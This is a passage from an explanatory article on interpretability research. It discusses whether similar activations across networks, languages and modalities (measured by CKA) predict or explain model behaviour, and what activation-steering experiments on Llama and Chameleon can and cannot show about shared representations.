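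The two groups in this comparison contain different images, and scores from different stimulus sets are hard to compare. If there were fewer disagreeing images, for example, chance similarity would raise their CKA score more. The reversal is therefore better evidence that similar activations can't explain agreement than that disagreement goes with greater similarity.

In a further experiment, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final classification layer of each robust network with a new one trained on the existing activations. The new classifiers were less accurate, which would normally make them disagree more, but they agreed more often than the original classifiers of either robust or ordinary networks, except in some pairs that included a poorly performing small network. Much of the original disagreement must therefore have come from how the final layers used the activations.

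Similarity can still help predict behaviour. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 language models play games in 276 pairings, including each model with itself. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess a secret word. The predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pairing than for the least similar. More similar pairs also cooperated more in other games and produced less novel writing, even after the researchers controlled for differences in model size and performance.

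These associations show that similarity can predict behaviour across a varied collection of models, but they don't show that shared geometry causes cooperation, or how any two models produce the behaviour. Models with similar activations may also have similar training data and wording, and the best predictor was similarity in the early layers, which are closest to the words. Oddly, the least similar pair, at 0.106, was two sizes of Gemma 3. This could be because models in that family have a few very large units, which CKA weights heavily.

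### Changing the shared component

To test whether a network uses what two stimulus sets have in common, a researcher has to change the common part and measure the effect on the outputs. In the earlier two-unit layer for English and French, the first unit encoded the language and the second encoded whether the dog was asleep. If later layers use the second unit in both languages, changing it from 1 to −1 should produce an output that describes the dog as awake, in the language of the input sentence. Changing the first unit should switch the output's language and leave the dog asleep. If no later layer uses the second unit, changing it will not affect the output, however similar it makes the representations of the two translations.

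Wu and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind after finding that translations and other matched inputs had similar activations in the middle layers of language models. In the first, Llama-2 and Llama-3 continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings of social media posts or product reviews. The researchers took the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17, multiplied it by 5 and added the result at the same layer at the start of the text. They repeated this with the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words. They steered in both the positive and negative directions.

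Without steering, Llama-2's Spanish continuations had an average sentiment score of 0.144. Steering in the negative direction with the English words lowered it to 0.097, while steering with the Spanish words left it at 0.143. Steering with the English words barely changed the text's relevance to its opening and only slightly reduced its fluency. Wu and colleagues report that steering with English worked about as well as steering in the text's own language, and sometimes better. Schut, Gal and Farquhar also found English directions more effective.

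This is good evidence that the middle layers use a representation of sentiment shared between English and Spanish, since random damage to the activations would be unlikely to shift sentiment in opposite directions depending on the sign of the change. But if the representation were completely shared, the English and Spanish words should have been about equally effective. The experiment also tests only a broad property of a text. A model could share sentiment across languages but represent who did what to whom separately in each language.

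The other experiments used English words to change how models processed sums, computer code, images and sounds.

| Input | Change | Predicted result | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 846 additions, such as "4=1+3" | Shift from "three" towards "two" at the plus sign | The model writes "2+1" instead of "3" | over 90% |
| 159 Python calls of the form "range(end)" | Shift from "end" towards "start" at the opening bracket | The model writes "range(0, end)" | 67% |
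| 48 changes to images with two colours | Replace the activations for one colour using English colour words | The model names the new colour and the unchanged one | over 80% |
| 1,000 animal sounds | Shift from the animal's name towards a mammal or non-mammal | The answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" changes | no rate, but the probability moved as predicted |

In each case, Wu and colleagues tried to rule out that the model was simply repeating the added word. With one colour in the picture, pushing the activations towards "red" might make the model say "red" regardless of how it had processed the picture. So they used two colours, changed the activations only where one of them appeared, and counted a success only if the model also named the other colour correctly. The question about mammals helps in a similar way, because its answer is "yes" or "no" rather than the name of the added animal.

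For sums, the predicted answer included an extra "+1" that was not part of the change. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the intervention affected the model's reasoning. A simpler explanation for the "+1" is that once the model has written "2", it can infer the missing 1 from "4=1+2" in its own text. The same "+1" might appear if a person had typed the "2". A better test of reasoning would look for an effect of the change that appears before the altered number does.

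The image experiment has a related difficulty. From one layer onwards, the researchers replaced the picture's activations with vectors derived from the model's output vocabulary. Success shows that later layers can use a word's vector where they normally receive part of a picture. It doesn't show that the picture's own activations normally contain a similar component, although the similarities between pictures and words make this more plausible. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the altered input resembles a mix of half image and half text. They reply that the model, Chameleon, never processed half an image in training, and that, unlike ordinary text, their change repeats the colour word at every altered patch and holds it constant across layers.

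### What an intervention can leave open

A successful intervention shows that changing a component's activations can affect the output, but the network may not rely on that component in ordinary use, especially if the change was much larger than any difference between real stimuli. Suppose a later layer adds up two units, each of which is 1 when the dog is asleep and −1 when it is awake, and answers "asleep" if the sum is positive. Changing the first unit from 1 to −10 reverses the answer, so a researcher might conclude that this unit alone determines it. Changing the unit to −1, its value when the dog is awake, only brings the sum to 0, which shows that something else contributes.

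Lampinen and colleagues warn about this problem, in which a strong intervention on one mechanism hides the effects of the others. A researcher can reduce it by keeping changes within the range that real stimuli produce. One way is to set the shared component for a French sentence to its value for a different English sentence, and check whether the answer changes to match. Removing the component altogether tests whether the network needs it. If performance falls in both languages, the network probably relies on the component for both. If performance doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the information, as in the example with two units.

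An intervention in one layer also shows little about how the model computed the component or how later layers use it. A model could extract sentiment from English and Spanish by different steps, store it in a common form, and then choose words in each language by different steps. The intervention would work in both languages, even though only the stored form was shared. To test whether the earlier and later steps are also shared, researchers would have to intervene in those layers too and check whether corresponding changes have corresponding effects in the two languages.

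Interventions can also miss important features because of how researchers choose what to test. If a similarity analysis mainly finds features with high variance, researchers will test those features, and every test may succeed while other important features remain undiscovered. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, under varied conditions, and asking which parts of it the known features fail to explain. In their small networks, changing the easy feature's component reverses one of the two outputs and never affects the other, so a researcher who recorded both would readily see that this feature does not explain the second output.
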